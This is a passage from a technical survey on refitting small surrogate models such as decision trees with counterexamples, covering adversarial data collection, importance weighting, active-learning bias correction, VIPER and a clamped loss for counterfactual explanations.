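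The detector lost some of its earlier corrections. The best second-round detector had a precision of 0.86 on the first round's held-out counterexamples. All four third-round detectors did worse, with one at 0.71, close to the original detector's 0.70. The training data still included other counterexamples from the first round. Some of this drop is probably a selection effect, because the second-round detector was the best of four and may have scored well partly by luck. Even so, a loop that tests only on ordinary inputs and the newest failures could undo old corrections without anyone noticing. Keeping held-out counterexamples from every round and testing each refit on them would help catch this.

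### Questions written to fool a model

Dreossi and colleagues didn't compare counterexamples with an equal number of new ordinary images, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from having more data. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran that comparison in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned crowd workers to three groups that wrote questions about the same pool of Wikipedia passages. One group earned a bonus for every question that the language model BERT got wrong, and another for every question that the model ELECTRA got wrong. The control group wrote questions with no model involved.

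Kaushik and colleagues built two training sets of 11,300 questions each from the questions aimed at BERT. One contained only questions that had fooled BERT, and the other was a random sample of all the questions, whether or not they had fooled it. The control group supplied a third set of the same size on the same passages. The researchers trained BERT, ELECTRA and a third model, RoBERTa, on each set, alone or together with 23,100 questions from the original dataset. The next table gives the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference on held-out questions from the original dataset, which serve as typical inputs.

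| Training questions | BERT | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23,100 original | 73.3 | 73.5 | 74.2 |
| 23,100 original + 11,300 control | 72.1 | 73.0 | 73.6 |
| 23,100 original + 11,300 that fooled BERT | 72.2 | 72.6 | 72.7 |
| 11,300 original | 66.1 | 70.6 | 71.8 |
| 11,300 control | 48.6 | 51.0 | 55.7 |
| 11,300 that fooled BERT | 34.5 | 41.4 | 41.0 |

Adding the failures to the original training questions lowered scores on typical questions by 0.9 to 1.5 points. Adding control questions lowered them by 0.5 to 1.2 points, and for BERT the drop was slightly larger than with the failures. So a good part of this small drop comes from adding questions that differ in style from the original ones, whether or not they fooled a model. The differences are also close to the variation between training runs. Adding the failures raised RoBERTa's score on held-out questions that had fooled BERT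 from 7.3 to 49.5.

Training without the original questions lowered scores far more. With 11,300 questions of each kind, BERT scored 66.1 after training on original questions, 48.6 after control questions and 34.5 after failures. The change of style accounts for 17.5 points of the 31.6-point drop, and keeping only the failures accounts for the other 14.1. Without the control group, the whole drop would have seemed to come from training on counterexamples.

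Kaushik and colleagues also tested the models on twelve question-answering datasets from other sources, such as news articles, trivia and biomedical papers. The results below compare RoBERTa trained with the three kinds of added question to RoBERTa trained on the original 23,100 questions alone.

| Questions added to the original set | Datasets where RoBERTa improved | Datasets where it got worse |
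|---|---|---|
| Control | 8 | 4 |
| Random selection from the group trying to fool BERT | 6 | 6 |
| Only those that fooled BERT | 2 | 10 |

A few of these changes are smaller than a point, but some losses with the fooling questions are large. RoBERTa fell from 74.4 to 61.3 on a dataset about relations between entities and from 39.7 to 28.2 on one built from web searches. Every row uses the same model and the same number of added questions, but the model got worse more often when the questions were selected more strictly for failure. The random selection includes questions that BERT answered correctly, so it resembles a refitting loop that keeps the inputs on which the surrogate and the network agree. Measuring only the drop in accuracy on the original test questions would have missed almost all of this.

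The mix of question types may explain this. Each set had 1,130 held-out questions, and 148 of the control questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT. "Who" questions fell from 220 to 159. BERT may have been good at questions about dates and people, so workers trying to earn a bonus would have had little reason to write them. Kaushik and colleagues found that more of the adversarial questions needed numerical reasoning, and one of the two datasets where RoBERTa improved was DROP, which is also an adversarial collection. A search for failures therefore gives a model more practice on what it does badly and less on what it does well.

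ELECTRA's figures on the other datasets are less trustworthy. Its results with the fooling questions are nearly identical to BERT's on eleven of the twelve, which looks like a copying error in the table.

### Twenty rounds instead of one

Kaushik and colleagues collected data in a single round, against models that never changed. They note that an earlier three-round study, on judging whether one sentence follows from another, found gains on the original test set after training on a mixture of old and new data. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* extends that task to 20 rounds and compares sentences collected with no model involved, against a fixed model, and against a model that the researchers updated after every round. The starting model was a RoBERTa already trained on three large datasets for the same kind of task.

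To test the models on non-adversarial inputs, the researchers wrote about 1,000 new sentences without using a model. The sentences were meant to be challenging, so they are not a sample of everyday use.

After the first four rounds, training on sentences written without a model gave the best accuracy, in line with Kaushik and colleagues' result. By round 20 the order had reversed. Training on data from the updating loop gave 84.4% accuracy, with 26% fewer errors than training on ordinary sentences, which implies about 79% for the latter. Training on data from the fixed-model loop gave an accuracy between the two. People scored 93.2%. The updating loop also used slightly less data, 6,911 verified sentences against 7,684 for the ordinary collection, though each of its sentences cost about twice as much to collect.

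The sentences from both loops also helped a different model, ALBERT, more than ordinary sentences did, though the advantage was smaller than for the model that workers were trying to fool. Training on the ordinary sentences raised ALBERT's accuracy from 69.1% to 83.1%, compared with 84.6% for sentences from the fixed-model loop and 85.8% for those from the updating loop.

On two existing datasets about other texts, all three final models were about as accurate as the starting model, so 20 rounds of adversarial data neither noticeably lowered accuracy there nor raised it.

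The updating loop produced more varied sentences, with fewer clues that let a model guess the answer without the passage. A model given only the sentence was right 69.7% of the time on these data, compared with 75.4% on the ordinary data. Updating the model matters because it can stop a trick from working, so workers can't keep using that trick to earn a bonus.

### Image classifiers under attack

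For image classifiers, the counterexamples are usually photographs with changes too slight to alter what a person sees. Raghunathan and colleagues found that training on them reduces accuracy on ordinary images, though the reduction shrinks as the training set grows.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) predicts that, as data and computing power increase, accuracy on attacked images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, will level off near 90%. Even with unlimited data, reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 GPUs.

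Human accuracy was also around 90%. In a small study, people judged that the original label no longer fitted roughly 10% of the attacked images, because the changes had altered what the image showed. A classifier trained on such an image with its old label learns a mistake. These figures are for accuracy under attack, so they don't directly measure the loss of accuracy on typical inputs, but wrong labels could explain part of the apparent conflict between ordinary and altered inputs.

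Surrogates avoid this source of accuracy loss because their labels are the network's own answers. But large neural networks have far more spare capacity than a tree with fifteen questions, so such a tree would probably lose more accuracy than the small amount these networks lost.

### Do capacity, share and source explain the differences?

According to the previous section's account, the loss of accuracy on typical inputs should depend on three things: whether the model class can fit both those inputs and the counterexamples, what share of the data the counterexamples make up, and where the counterexamples come from. Each study above varied some of these, but none varied all three while measuring accuracy on typical inputs.

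Dreossi and colleagues varied the share of counterexamples in the training data most directly. Adding more counterexamples made no consistent difference on the original test set. In the second round, precision fell steadily from 0.995 with the smallest addition to 0.990 with the largest, but the first and third rounds showed no such trend. All the scores were close to 1, so any differences were small. The share therefore doesn't determine the loss of accuracy on typical inputs by itself, as the theory predicts.

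In the question-answering study, counterexamples made up either a third of the training set (11,300 of 34,400 questions) or all of it. Accuracy on typical inputs fell by about one point in the first case and by more than thirty in the second. The mixture argument would predict this, but the two training sets also differed in size and style, and the study tested no shares in between.

There is better evidence on how the source of the counterexamples matters. Kaushik and colleagues assigned the writers at random and kept the number of questions fixed, so their mixed results are the clearest demonstration that selecting examples the model fails on can itself lower accuracy. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* finds that failures collected against a model that is updated between rounds are more useful than those collected against a fixed model, and that the benefit takes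 more than a few rounds to appear.

Dreossi and colleagues also varied the source of the added images, but reported results only on counterexamples. Adding 750 counterexamples from any of four search methods raised average precision on the counterexample test sets by 14 to 16 points, while cropping, flipping and blurring existing images raised it by only 5. The researchers then looked for patterns in the failures and generated matching images, such as scenes with unusual car models or cluttered backgrounds. With 250 of these images, the detector did about as well as it had with 750 from some of the other searches. Choosing counterexamples carefully can thus give a similar correction with a third as many images, which matters more for a small surrogate than for a detector with spare capacity.

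The evidence is weakest for capacity, meaning how much a model can represent, although this is the factor on which surrogates differ most from the models in these experiments. Dreossi and colleagues used only one detector. Kaushik and colleagues used three language models of similar size, and capacity alone doesn't explain their results. Adding the questions that had fooled BERT improved BERT on ten of the twelve other datasets but made RoBERTa worse on ten. BERT started much lower, at 19.4 against RoBERTa's 47.7 on the biomedical questions, so it had more to gain from any extra data. How well a model already does on ordinary inputs seems to matter as well as its capacity.

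König and colleagues come closest to varying the size of a tree. They ran their loop on pruned and unpruned versions of the same trees and found no evidence that pruning made a difference. This is a mild test, because their pruning removes only parts of the tree that don't affect its actions. Both versions therefore start with the same behaviour, though the pruned one has fewer nodes to adjust later. The experiment measured how many steps they could prove safe, not the average score.

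Two other papers support the role of capacity, though neither uses counterexamples in the sense meant here. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) copies decision trees and random forests using points on the other side of their decision boundaries, much as in the lending example. Copying is easier when the surrogate's model class contains the target, as it does here, and the paper's method eventually reaches perfect fidelity. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) cites earlier evidence that a small tree imitating a complex policy performs poorly because imitation uses its limited capacity ineffectively. Neither paper measures how much accuracy on typical inputs falls when counterexamples are added to a tree that is already too small.

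Farooq and Iqbal's drone study already has most of what a direct test would need: labelled situations, a held-out set and trees of three depths. Researchers could add counterexamples to the fitting data at shares such as 5%, 20% and 50%, refit at each depth, and measure fidelity on the held-out situations. Half of the counterexamples could come from random sampling and half from a solver, in separate runs. Each refit would also need a control like Kaushik and colleagues', in which the same number of fresh typical inputs replaces the counterexamples. Without the control, any fidelity lost to the instability of greedy trees would be wrongly attributed to the counterexamples.

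## Can weighting or extra sampling restore the typical distribution?

As counterexamples accumulate, they can pull a refit away from typical inputs. To prevent this, one can give each counterexample less weight or add typical inputs alongside them. Several schemes do one or the other, but they require different information about the search that produced the counterexamples, and often that information can't be known.

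### A fixed total weight

The simplest scheme gives the counterexamples a constant share μ of the objective, however many there are:

$$(1-\mu)\,e_T(g) + \mu\,e_C(g)$$

As before, e_T and e_C are the surrogate's error rates on the n typical inputs and the k counterexamples. An unweighted refit minimises the same expression with k/(n + k) in place of μ. If each typical input weighs 1, fixing μ is equivalent to splitting a total weight of W = μn/(1 − μ) equally among the counterexamples, so each new counterexample reduces the weight of the others.

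When the counterexamples have total weight W, the earlier bound of k/n on the loss of an exact refit becomes W/n. Giving them 5% of the total weight therefore limits the extra error on the fitted typical inputs to 5.3 percentage points, whether the search has returned 50 counterexamples or 50,000.

In the running example, suppose a search has added 1,000 points from the band to the 1,000 typical inputs. Without weights, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.92. If W is the total weight of the added points, the threshold stays at 0.5 when 20 + W is less than 400, so W has to be under 380.

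| Total weight W | Share μ | Errors with threshold 0.5 | Errors with threshold 0.92 | Fidelity of the refit | Counterexamples corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (unweighted) | 50% | 1,020 | 400 | 60% | all |
| 500 | 33% | 520 | 400 | 60% | all |
| 379 | 27.5% | 399 | 400 | 98% | none |
| 250 | 20% | 270 | 400 | 98% | none |

The method doesn't specify how to choose μ. The safe limit of 380 comes from the gap between the two thresholds, which nobody knows before fitting. In the earlier example of a greedy tree, the best first question made only five fewer errors than its rival, so a total weight of six would have been enough to replace the whole tree. Choosing μ therefore requires fitting the surrogate at several values and comparing fidelity on held-out typical inputs. A constant share also gives each counterexample too much weight when there are few of them. With μ at 20%, a single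 counterexample would weigh as much as 250 typical inputs, so it is safer to treat W as a ceiling and let each counterexample weigh at most 1.

Adversarial training of image classifiers commonly uses a fixed mix. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, use a loss of this form:

$$L_{\text{robust}} = L_{\text{standard}} + \beta\,L_{\text{reg}}$$

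L_standard is the usual loss on the ordinary image, and L_reg measures how much the classifier's output can change when that image is slightly altered. The weight β is constant throughout training, and each image is paired with one altered version, so the altered images never outnumber the ordinary ones.

Accuracy on ordinary images still falls. In a comparison on CIFAR-10 by Raghunathan and colleagues, ordinary training reached 95.2% accuracy on ordinary images and 0.8% under attack. TRADES, the method that introduced this kind of loss, reached 84.0% and 55.4%. A fixed mix keeps the drop in ordinary accuracy from growing with the length of the search, but the drop can still be about eleven points.

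### Importance weights

Importance weighting replaces the arbitrary μ with a calculated weight. If P is the typical distribution and Q is the distribution of the fitting data, each input gets the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Inputs that the fitting data contain too often count for less, and the weighted error rate is, on average, the error rate on typical inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[w(x)\,\mathbf{1}[g(x)\neq f(x)]\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[\mathbf{1}[g(x)\neq f(x)]\big] = 1 - \mathrm{Fid}_P(g)$$

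For a refit, Q is a mixture of typical inputs and search results, so the weight at x is, up to a constant factor, the fraction of the pooled data around x that came from the typical sample. In the toy band, the pool has 20 typical inputs and 1,000 counterexamples, so each band point weighs 20/1,020, or about 0.02, and all 1,020 together weigh 20. Every input outside the band weighs 1. The threshold at 0.5 then has a weighted error of 20, compared with 400 for the threshold at 0.92, so the refit returns to 98% fidelity but is wrong on every counterexample.

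This is the surrogate that the 1,000 typical inputs would have given on their own, which is no coincidence. Those inputs were already a fair sample of P, and the weights only make the pool imitate that sample. A common rule for what a weighted dataset is worth is its *effective sample size*, roughly the number of equally weighted points that would give an equally precise estimate:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{980 + 1{,}020 \times 0.0196^2} \approx 1{,}020$$

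The pool has 2,000 points but an effective sample size of about 1,020, so the thousand counterexamples add about as much as 20 more typical inputs would. Even that overstates their value here, because the total weight of the band comes from the 20 typical inputs in it. The pool's estimate of the error at 0.5 is therefore no more precise than before.

The weights do help when the fitting algorithm has a minimum leaf size. In the earlier example with a 50-point minimum, an unweighted refit with six to nine counterexamples lowered fidelity. With importance weights, the zeros in the leaf that covers the band weigh 20 in total, however many counterexamples are added. The leaf switches to 0 only when it holds fewer than 20 ordinary inputs labelled 1, which takes at least eleven counterexamples, and it then fixes more typical inputs than it breaks. This assumes that the minimum counts points. If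 it counts weight, the band can never have a leaf of its own.

All this requires Q, which is unknown for most searches. Random sampling has a known density, but a solver or an optimiser returns whichever disagreement its procedure reaches first, and no one can state the probability of that input. If it always returns x = 0.91, the correct weight is zero, because a single point has probability zero under a uniform P. Inputs that are possible but extremely rare in use get weights close to zero. If the band runs only from 0.90 to 0.90002, 401 counterexamples from it should have a total weight of 0.02. This weighting prevents the drop to 60% fidelity that an unweighted refit causes in that case, but the refit would have been the same without the search.

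One can estimate the weights by counting typical inputs and counterexamples in a region, or by training a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The result of counting depends on the size of the region. The region above 0.90 contains 100 typical inputs and 1,000 counterexamples, so counting over all of it gives each point a weight of 0.09. The band's total weight is then 93 instead of 20, and the estimated error of the good threshold rises from 2% to 9.3%. With many features, the counterexamples get too little weight instead. Inputs from an optimiser often have traces of their origin, such as values exactly on the edge of the permitted range. A classifier that finds such a trace separates the groups perfectly and gives every counterexample a weight of zero.

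### Searches with known probabilities

Active learning has a version of this problem with an exact solution. There, labels are expensive, so the learner chooses which inputs to have labelled, and its choices skew the data. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, leave each choice to a coin with a known bias:

1. An unlabelled input x_t arrives from the typical distribution.
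2. The algorithm picks a probability p_t, which is higher when the remaining candidate models disagree more about x_t.
3. It requests the label with probability p_t.
4. If it does so, it stores the example with weight 1/p_t.
5. It fits the model with the lowest weighted error on the stored examples.

An input with sampling probability p_t = 0.1 enters the data one time in ten and then gets a weight of ten, so the weighted error is right on average. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that the weighted error of every model in a finite class converges to its true error if p_t never falls below some fixed p_min above zero. The guarantee weakens quickly as p_min shrinks. In the worst case, the method needs 2/p_min² times as many examples as ordinary learning, or 200 times as many at p_min = 0.1. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026) analyses the same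 weighted scheme.

The experiment used decision trees. Ten trees, each fitted to a resampled version of the first tenth of the data, voted on every later input. The more they disagreed, the more likely the input was to be labeled, with a minimum probability of 0.1. A standard tree learner was then fitted to a subset chosen in proportion to the weights.

| Dataset | Error with weighted selection | Error with all labels | Share of labels used |
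|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 14.1% | 14.5% | 40% |
| letter | 13.8% | 13.0% | 75% |
| pima | 23.3% | 26.4% | 67.6% |
| spambase | 9.0% | 8.9% | 44.2% |
| yeast | 28.8% | 28.6% | 82.2% |

The trees did about as well with fewer labels. The largest gap, on pima, was seven people in a test set of 230. But the experiment didn't include a tree fitted to the same selected inputs without weights, so it doesn't show how much the weights contributed.

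*On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) points out that the correction is exact because the algorithm knows how biased its own selection was. A refinement loop can know this too if it searches by random sampling. Suppose it draws 50,000 typical inputs for the toy surrogate and labels them all with the network. It keeps every disagreement, about 1,000 of them, with weight 1. It keeps each of the 49,000 agreements with probability 2%, which leaves about 980, with weight 50. Half of the fitting data are now counterexamples, yet the threshold at 0.5 has a weighted error of about 1,000, compared with about 20,000 for the threshold at 0.92. The band points again weigh a fiftieth as much as the rest, but here the weight comes from a known sampling rate instead of a guess.

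Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, handle the more common case in which the learner picks from a fixed pool without putting anything back. If the pool has N inputs and the learner will pick M of them, the input it picks at step m with probability q gets the weight

$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q} - 1\right)$$

When every remaining input is equally likely to be picked, the m-th pick has probability q = 1/(N − m + 1) and a weight of 1. With a pool of N = 1,000 and M = 100 picks, a first pick that was ten times as likely as average has a weight of 0.19, and one that was a tenth as likely has a weight of 9.1. The weights approach 1 as M approaches N, because picking the whole pool leaves no selection bias to correct.

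Weighting works only if every input in the pool has some chance of selection. If a search ignores a set of inputs, the estimated error omits the error on that set. Suppose a search over a pool of 1,000 typical inputs for the toy network returns only disagreements with the threshold at 0.5. It never picks anything outside the band, so the threshold at 0.92 appears to make no errors, although its true error is 40%. No weights on the band points can fix this, because the errors are elsewhere. For a search that always takes the highest-scoring input, Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking at random with some small probability ε. A refit that keeps its original typical inputs avoids the worst of the problem, since they include the kinds of input the search ignores.

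### Removing the bias can make the model worse

Farquhar and colleagues then trained models with and without the correction. For linear regression on data that no straight line fits well, the corrected line was close to the one fitted to the whole pool, and its test loss was lower. For a Bayesian neural network with about 80,000 parameters that classified handwritten digits, the corrected version had slightly worse test loss and accuracy, even though its estimate of the error was unbiased and no noisier than the uncorrected one. When they varied the dataset and the training method, the corrected version's results were similar or slightly worse.

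They explain this with a second bias. Any model tends to do better on its training data than on new data, so its training error is too low. Active selection picks hard inputs, which makes the training error too high. In a flexible network the two biases can be of similar size and partly cancel, so removing only the selection bias leaves the other with nothing to offset it. A linear model barely overfits, so selection bias is the only one that matters and removing it helps.

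A short tree fitted to thousands of inputs can't memorise its data, so correcting the distribution should help. A deep tree with only a few points in each leaf comes closer to memorising its data, as a neural network can, so the correction should help less. Farquhar and colleagues didn't test trees, so this is an inference from their explanation.

### Adding typical inputs

The network can label any input with little compute, so one can leave the counterexamples unweighted and sample more typical inputs. With k = 500 counterexamples and n = 10,000 typical inputs, k/n is 5%, and an exact refit loses at most 5 percentage points of agreement with the network on the typical inputs. A loop that adds 50 counterexamples per round keeps this ratio if it also adds 1,000 typical inputs per round. The toy threshold stays at 0.5 as long as k is below 0.38n, so keeping it there with 1,000 counterexamples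 from the band takes at least 2,632 typical inputs.

Adding fresh typical inputs requires no knowledge of how the search works, so it is the most practical of these schemes for counterexamples from a solver. Weighting each of the 1,000 old typical inputs by ten gives the same ratio of typical inputs to counterexamples as drawing 10,000 fresh ones, but adds no new information. With the fresh inputs, the toy band holds 200 typical points instead of 20, so a tree that needs 50 points per leaf can isolate the band exactly without any counterexamples. Fresh inputs also protect the structure of a greedy tree. In the greedy-tree example, if the first question's lead grew in proportion to the data, it would be 50 errors in 10,000, and ten counterexamples couldn't overturn it.

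Extra sampling is limited by the supply of inputs. A simulator can produce as many situations as needed, but a hospital with 1,000 patient records can't get more patients from its files, and invented records may not be typical. Extra sampling will also add few points to a region that typical inputs reach only once in 50,000 draws.

*SurroCBM* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trains a tree-based surrogate on extra inputs labelled by the networks it imitates. The surrogate reduces an image to a few numerical concepts and passes them to a small soft decision tree, in which each question gives a probability instead of a yes or no. It also contains a generator that turns concept values back into images. After the initial fit, Pan and colleagues generated new images of three-digit numbers, labelled them with the original classifiers, and continued training.

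| Question the classifier answers | Nodes in the tree | Score before extra data | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the first digit? | 2 | 93.6% | 96.0% |
| Is the number odd or even? | 2 | 93.9% | 95.3% |
| Are the last two digits the same? | 8 | 88.2% | 94.5% |
| What is the sum of the digits? | 27 | 51.6% | 73.2% |

The score, which measures how well the surrogate reproduces the classifier, rose on all four tasks, and the gains were larger when the original training data were scarce. But the added images came from the surrogate's own generator, not from a stated typical distribution. The continued training also changed the neural network that extracts the concepts, so the gains can't be attributed to the trees alone. None of the added images were counterexamples, so the experiment doesn't show how many extra inputs are needed to offset counterexamples.

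### Evidence from robust self-training

Robust self-training is the best-tested scheme of this kind. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that it does not reduce ordinary accuracy in linear regression. Carmon and colleagues use an ordinary classifier to label extra images, then apply the robust loss to both these and the originally labelled images, with an adjustable weight on the extra images.

Adding 500,000 photographs to the 50,000 labelled images in CIFAR-10 raised accuracy under attack from 55.4% to 62.5% and accuracy on ordinary images from 84.9% to 89.7%. The first 100,000 extra images gave about half of the gain. In a separate test, the extra images still helped noticeably when only half of them were relevant to the task, which suggests that samples from a rough approximation of the typical distribution may still be useful.

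Carmon and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost when a model labels the extra training images, using a collection of house-number photographs whose extra images already had true labels. Training with 531,000 extra images labelled by a classifier gave 97.1% accuracy on ordinary images and 86.0% under attack, compared with 97.5% and 86.4% with the true labels. A surrogate avoids even this small loss, because its correct labels are the outputs of the network it imitates.

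Robust self-training doesn't lower the counterexample share, though, because each added image comes with an altered version of itself. It therefore supports the claim that more data reduce the loss caused by having too little, but it doesn't test diluting k with a larger n. Raghunathan and colleagues do provide evidence that the ordinary part of the extra data matters. One method in their comparison used the same 500,000 images only to make the classifier's answers stable, without fitting labels to them, and reached 83.2% accuracy on ordinary images. Robust self-training with TRADES, which also fits the labels, reached 89.7%.

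The extra data didn't fully restore accuracy on ordinary images. Robust self-training reached at most 91.8% in that comparison, 3.4 points below ordinary training. With smaller alterations, robust self-training beat ordinary training at every dataset size.

### Do the weights keep their effect?

The effect of weighting can fade as a neural network trains. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs while weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights changed how many images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, this effect had almost disappeared. Networks trained with different weights agreed on 82% of test images, slightly more than the 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting point.

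The likely reason is that a large network can classify its whole training set correctly, so there are no errors left for the example weights to balance. Further training mainly increases the network's confidence, and the decision boundary ends up depending on where the nearest points lie rather than on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of this.

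The effect of weighting lasts longer than these results might suggest. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT, the effect took more than 100 passes through the training data to disappear, while people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. A penalty on large network weights restored some of the effect, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. Removing examples from one class also had a lasting effect, and weighting the loss didn't undo it.

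None of this applies to a short tree or rule list. Byrd and Lipton exclude models too small to fit their data, and the threshold in the toy example did move with the weights. But a tree grown until every leaf contains only one answer gets all its fitting data right under any weights, as the large networks do. The weights can still change which splits it uses.

Weighting does work on small surrogates, but it can only affect which inputs the surrogate gets wrong, and adding typical inputs doesn't change this. Removing the errors requires a richer class of surrogates, such as thresholds with one exception interval.

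Even then, the choice of weight can matter if the fit penalizes complexity. The Keep-Regrow algorithm of Simmons and colleagues accepts the exception only if it removes more than 25 errors. With full importance weights, the band counts for 20 errors however many counterexamples the search returns, so the algorithm never accepts it. Giving the counterexamples a fixed total weight of 10 raises the count to 30, so the tree adds the exception and matches the network everywhere.

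## Which fitting objectives treat counterexamples differently from ordinary inputs?

Weighting and extra sampling both steer a refit back towards the highest fidelity on typical inputs, which isn't always what the user needs. Someone who lets the surrogate run a machine cares more about serious mistakes than about how often it matches the network, and a safety engineer may need a requirement to hold on every input. Several published fitting objectives include these aims.

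### Weighting by consequence

In VIPER, the algorithm behind the toy Pong tree, Bastani and colleagues give each state s the weight

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

V(s) is the total reward the network would collect from s onwards. Q(s,a) is the total if it took action a first and then carried on as usual. The weight w(s) is V(s) minus the lowest Q(s,a), which is the most reward the network can lose through one wrong move in s. When the ball is moving away from the paddle, every move leads to much the same score, so the weight is close to zero. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the weight is large.

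VIPER adds a resampling step to the DAgger loop. Before each fit, it draws a new dataset from the combined one, picking each state with probability proportional to its weight w(s). CART then fits the tree to the drawn data and needs no modification, because the weights only affect which states are drawn.

Bastani and colleagues justify the idea with an example in which the worse of two policies agrees with the network more often. An agent starts at position 0 in a corridor that runs from −9 to 9. It earns 30 points for stepping down at −8 and 29.5 for reaching 9. The network moves the agent left to −8 and then down, but the surrogate class contains only "always go left" and "always go right". Always going left disagrees with the network at just one of the ten positions visited, −8, but the agent misses the reward there and earns nothing. Always going right disagrees at nine of the ten positions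 visited and earns 29.5.

Bastani and colleagues penalize the surrogate by the reward its own action loses, V(s) − Q(s, g(s)). The penalty for going left at position −8 is 30. The penalty for going right is zero before position 8, because there is still time to turn back, and 0.5 at position 8. They prove that these penalties add up to exactly the reward that the surrogate loses compared with the network.

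However, w(s) uses the worst action instead of the surrogate's own. In the corridor, trying to step down anywhere except at −8 ends the game with no reward, so the worst action loses 30 in reward at every position from −8 to 8. The weights at those positions are therefore equal, and "always go left" still looks better. VIPER would thus fail on the example that motivates it. A tree algorithm could avoid this by storing the loss from every action in every state and giving each leaf the action with the lowest total loss.

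The weights help on a real game, Atari Pong, where a player scores between −21 and 21. Bastani and colleagues fitted trees of depth 4 to 16 with VIPER and with unweighted DAgger, then recorded the smallest tree that reached each score.

| Score reached | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with unweighted DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 (perfect) | 769 | 7,967 |

The smaller perfect tree is also quicker to check. Computing how far an input can move before the tree's action changes took under 3 seconds per input, compared with 36 to 40 seconds for the larger tree. But the smaller tree still has 769 nodes, which few people would read, and harder tasks need larger trees. For a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, while the network scored 4,189.

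When a network outputs only a probability for each action, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of that probability in place of Q(s,a). The weight is then the difference in log probability between the network's chosen action and its least likely one. With two actions, a 98% to 2% preference gives a weight of 3.9, and a 51% to 49% preference gives 0.04. The same formula would work for a classifier, though a network's confidence is a poor measure of how serious a mistake would be.

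This objective suits someone who will run the surrogate in place of the network. It gives up agreement with the network where the choice of action matters little, so the tree's answer there isn't evidence of what the network does. Bastani and colleagues report the Pong trees' scores but not how often their moves matched the network's, so the loss of fidelity is unknown. In the running example, suppose a mistake in the band from 0.90 to 0.92 does 25 times as much harm as one elsewhere. On 1,000 typical inputs, the threshold at 0.5 then has a weighted error of 500, and the threshold at 0.92 has 400. The fit moves to 0.92 without any added counterexamples, which is correct for this user even though fidelity falls from 98% to 60%.

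VIPER's weights don't limit a search's influence on the fit, either. If a search returns a thousand similar states where mistakes are serious, each one counts at its full weight when VIPER resamples the data. If the sampling rate is known, multiplying w(s) by the importance weight would fix this, so that the fit minimised the expected loss on typical inputs.

Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, find that VIPER, whose supposed strength is small trees, uses some of a small tree's few questions on states that the finished tree never reaches. Their method instead maximises the reward directly. It writes the game and the tree as one optimisation problem, whose variables include the tree's questions and how often the agent takes each action in each state. The solver searches for the best tree of a given size and can eventually prove that no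 better one exists. With seven questions, these trees performed close to the best unrestricted policy in 8 of 13 environments, and small trees from VIPER did significantly worse than the optimal ones.

The method needs a complete list of the states and the probability of every transition, and in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The network doesn't appear in the objective, so the result is a good small policy but no longer a surrogate, and it can't help anyone understand the network.

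### Relaxing the label

Some inputs provide information beyond their label. In Dissanayake and Dutta's lending example, the "approved" points, called counterfactual explanations, lie almost exactly on the network's decision boundary. An ordinary fit treats them like any other approved points, so its own boundary shifts towards the rejected side.

Suppose the network decides loans on income alone and approves incomes of 50,000 or more. Someone outside the bank has data on rejected applicants earning 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000, all of whom received 50,000 as their counterfactual. A fit that leaves equal room on both sides puts its boundary at 45,000, so it approves an applicant earning 47,000 whom the network rejects. Adding approved applicants who earn far more than 50,000 doesn't move the boundary, because the nearest points on each side determine its position. The error shrinks only if the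 data include a rejected applicant with an income closer to 50,000.

Dissanayake and Dutta's *clamped loss* treats the two kinds of point differently. Let p be the surrogate's estimated probability of approval, and let L(p, y) = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p) be the usual loss for a label y. Then

$$L_k(p,y) = \begin{cases} L(p,y) & \text{for an ordinary input, with } y = 0 \text{ or } 1 \\ L(p,k) - L(k,k) & \text{for a counterfactual, if } p \le k \\ 0 & \text{for a counterfactual, if } p > k \end{cases}$$

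with k usually set to 0.5. A counterfactual adds to the loss only while the surrogate puts it on the wrong side. At p = 0.3, it contributes 0.09, compared with 1.20 if it had the ordinary label 1. At p = 0.5, it contributes nothing, while an ordinary label still contributes 0.69 and keeps pushing the boundary away from the point. Setting k to 1 gives back the ordinary loss. Dissanayake and Dutta also tried forcing p to be exactly 0.5 at every counterfactual, which did worse. Some counterfactuals lie well inside the approval region, where p should be higher.

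They compared the clamped loss with ordinary labels on four datasets, using 400 queries and averaging over 100 repetitions. The table shows the percentage fidelity of a surrogate with the same layers as the network.

| Dataset | Held-out records, ordinary labels | Held-out records, clamped | Uniform inputs, ordinary labels | Uniform inputs, clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 91 | 94 | 84 | 91 |
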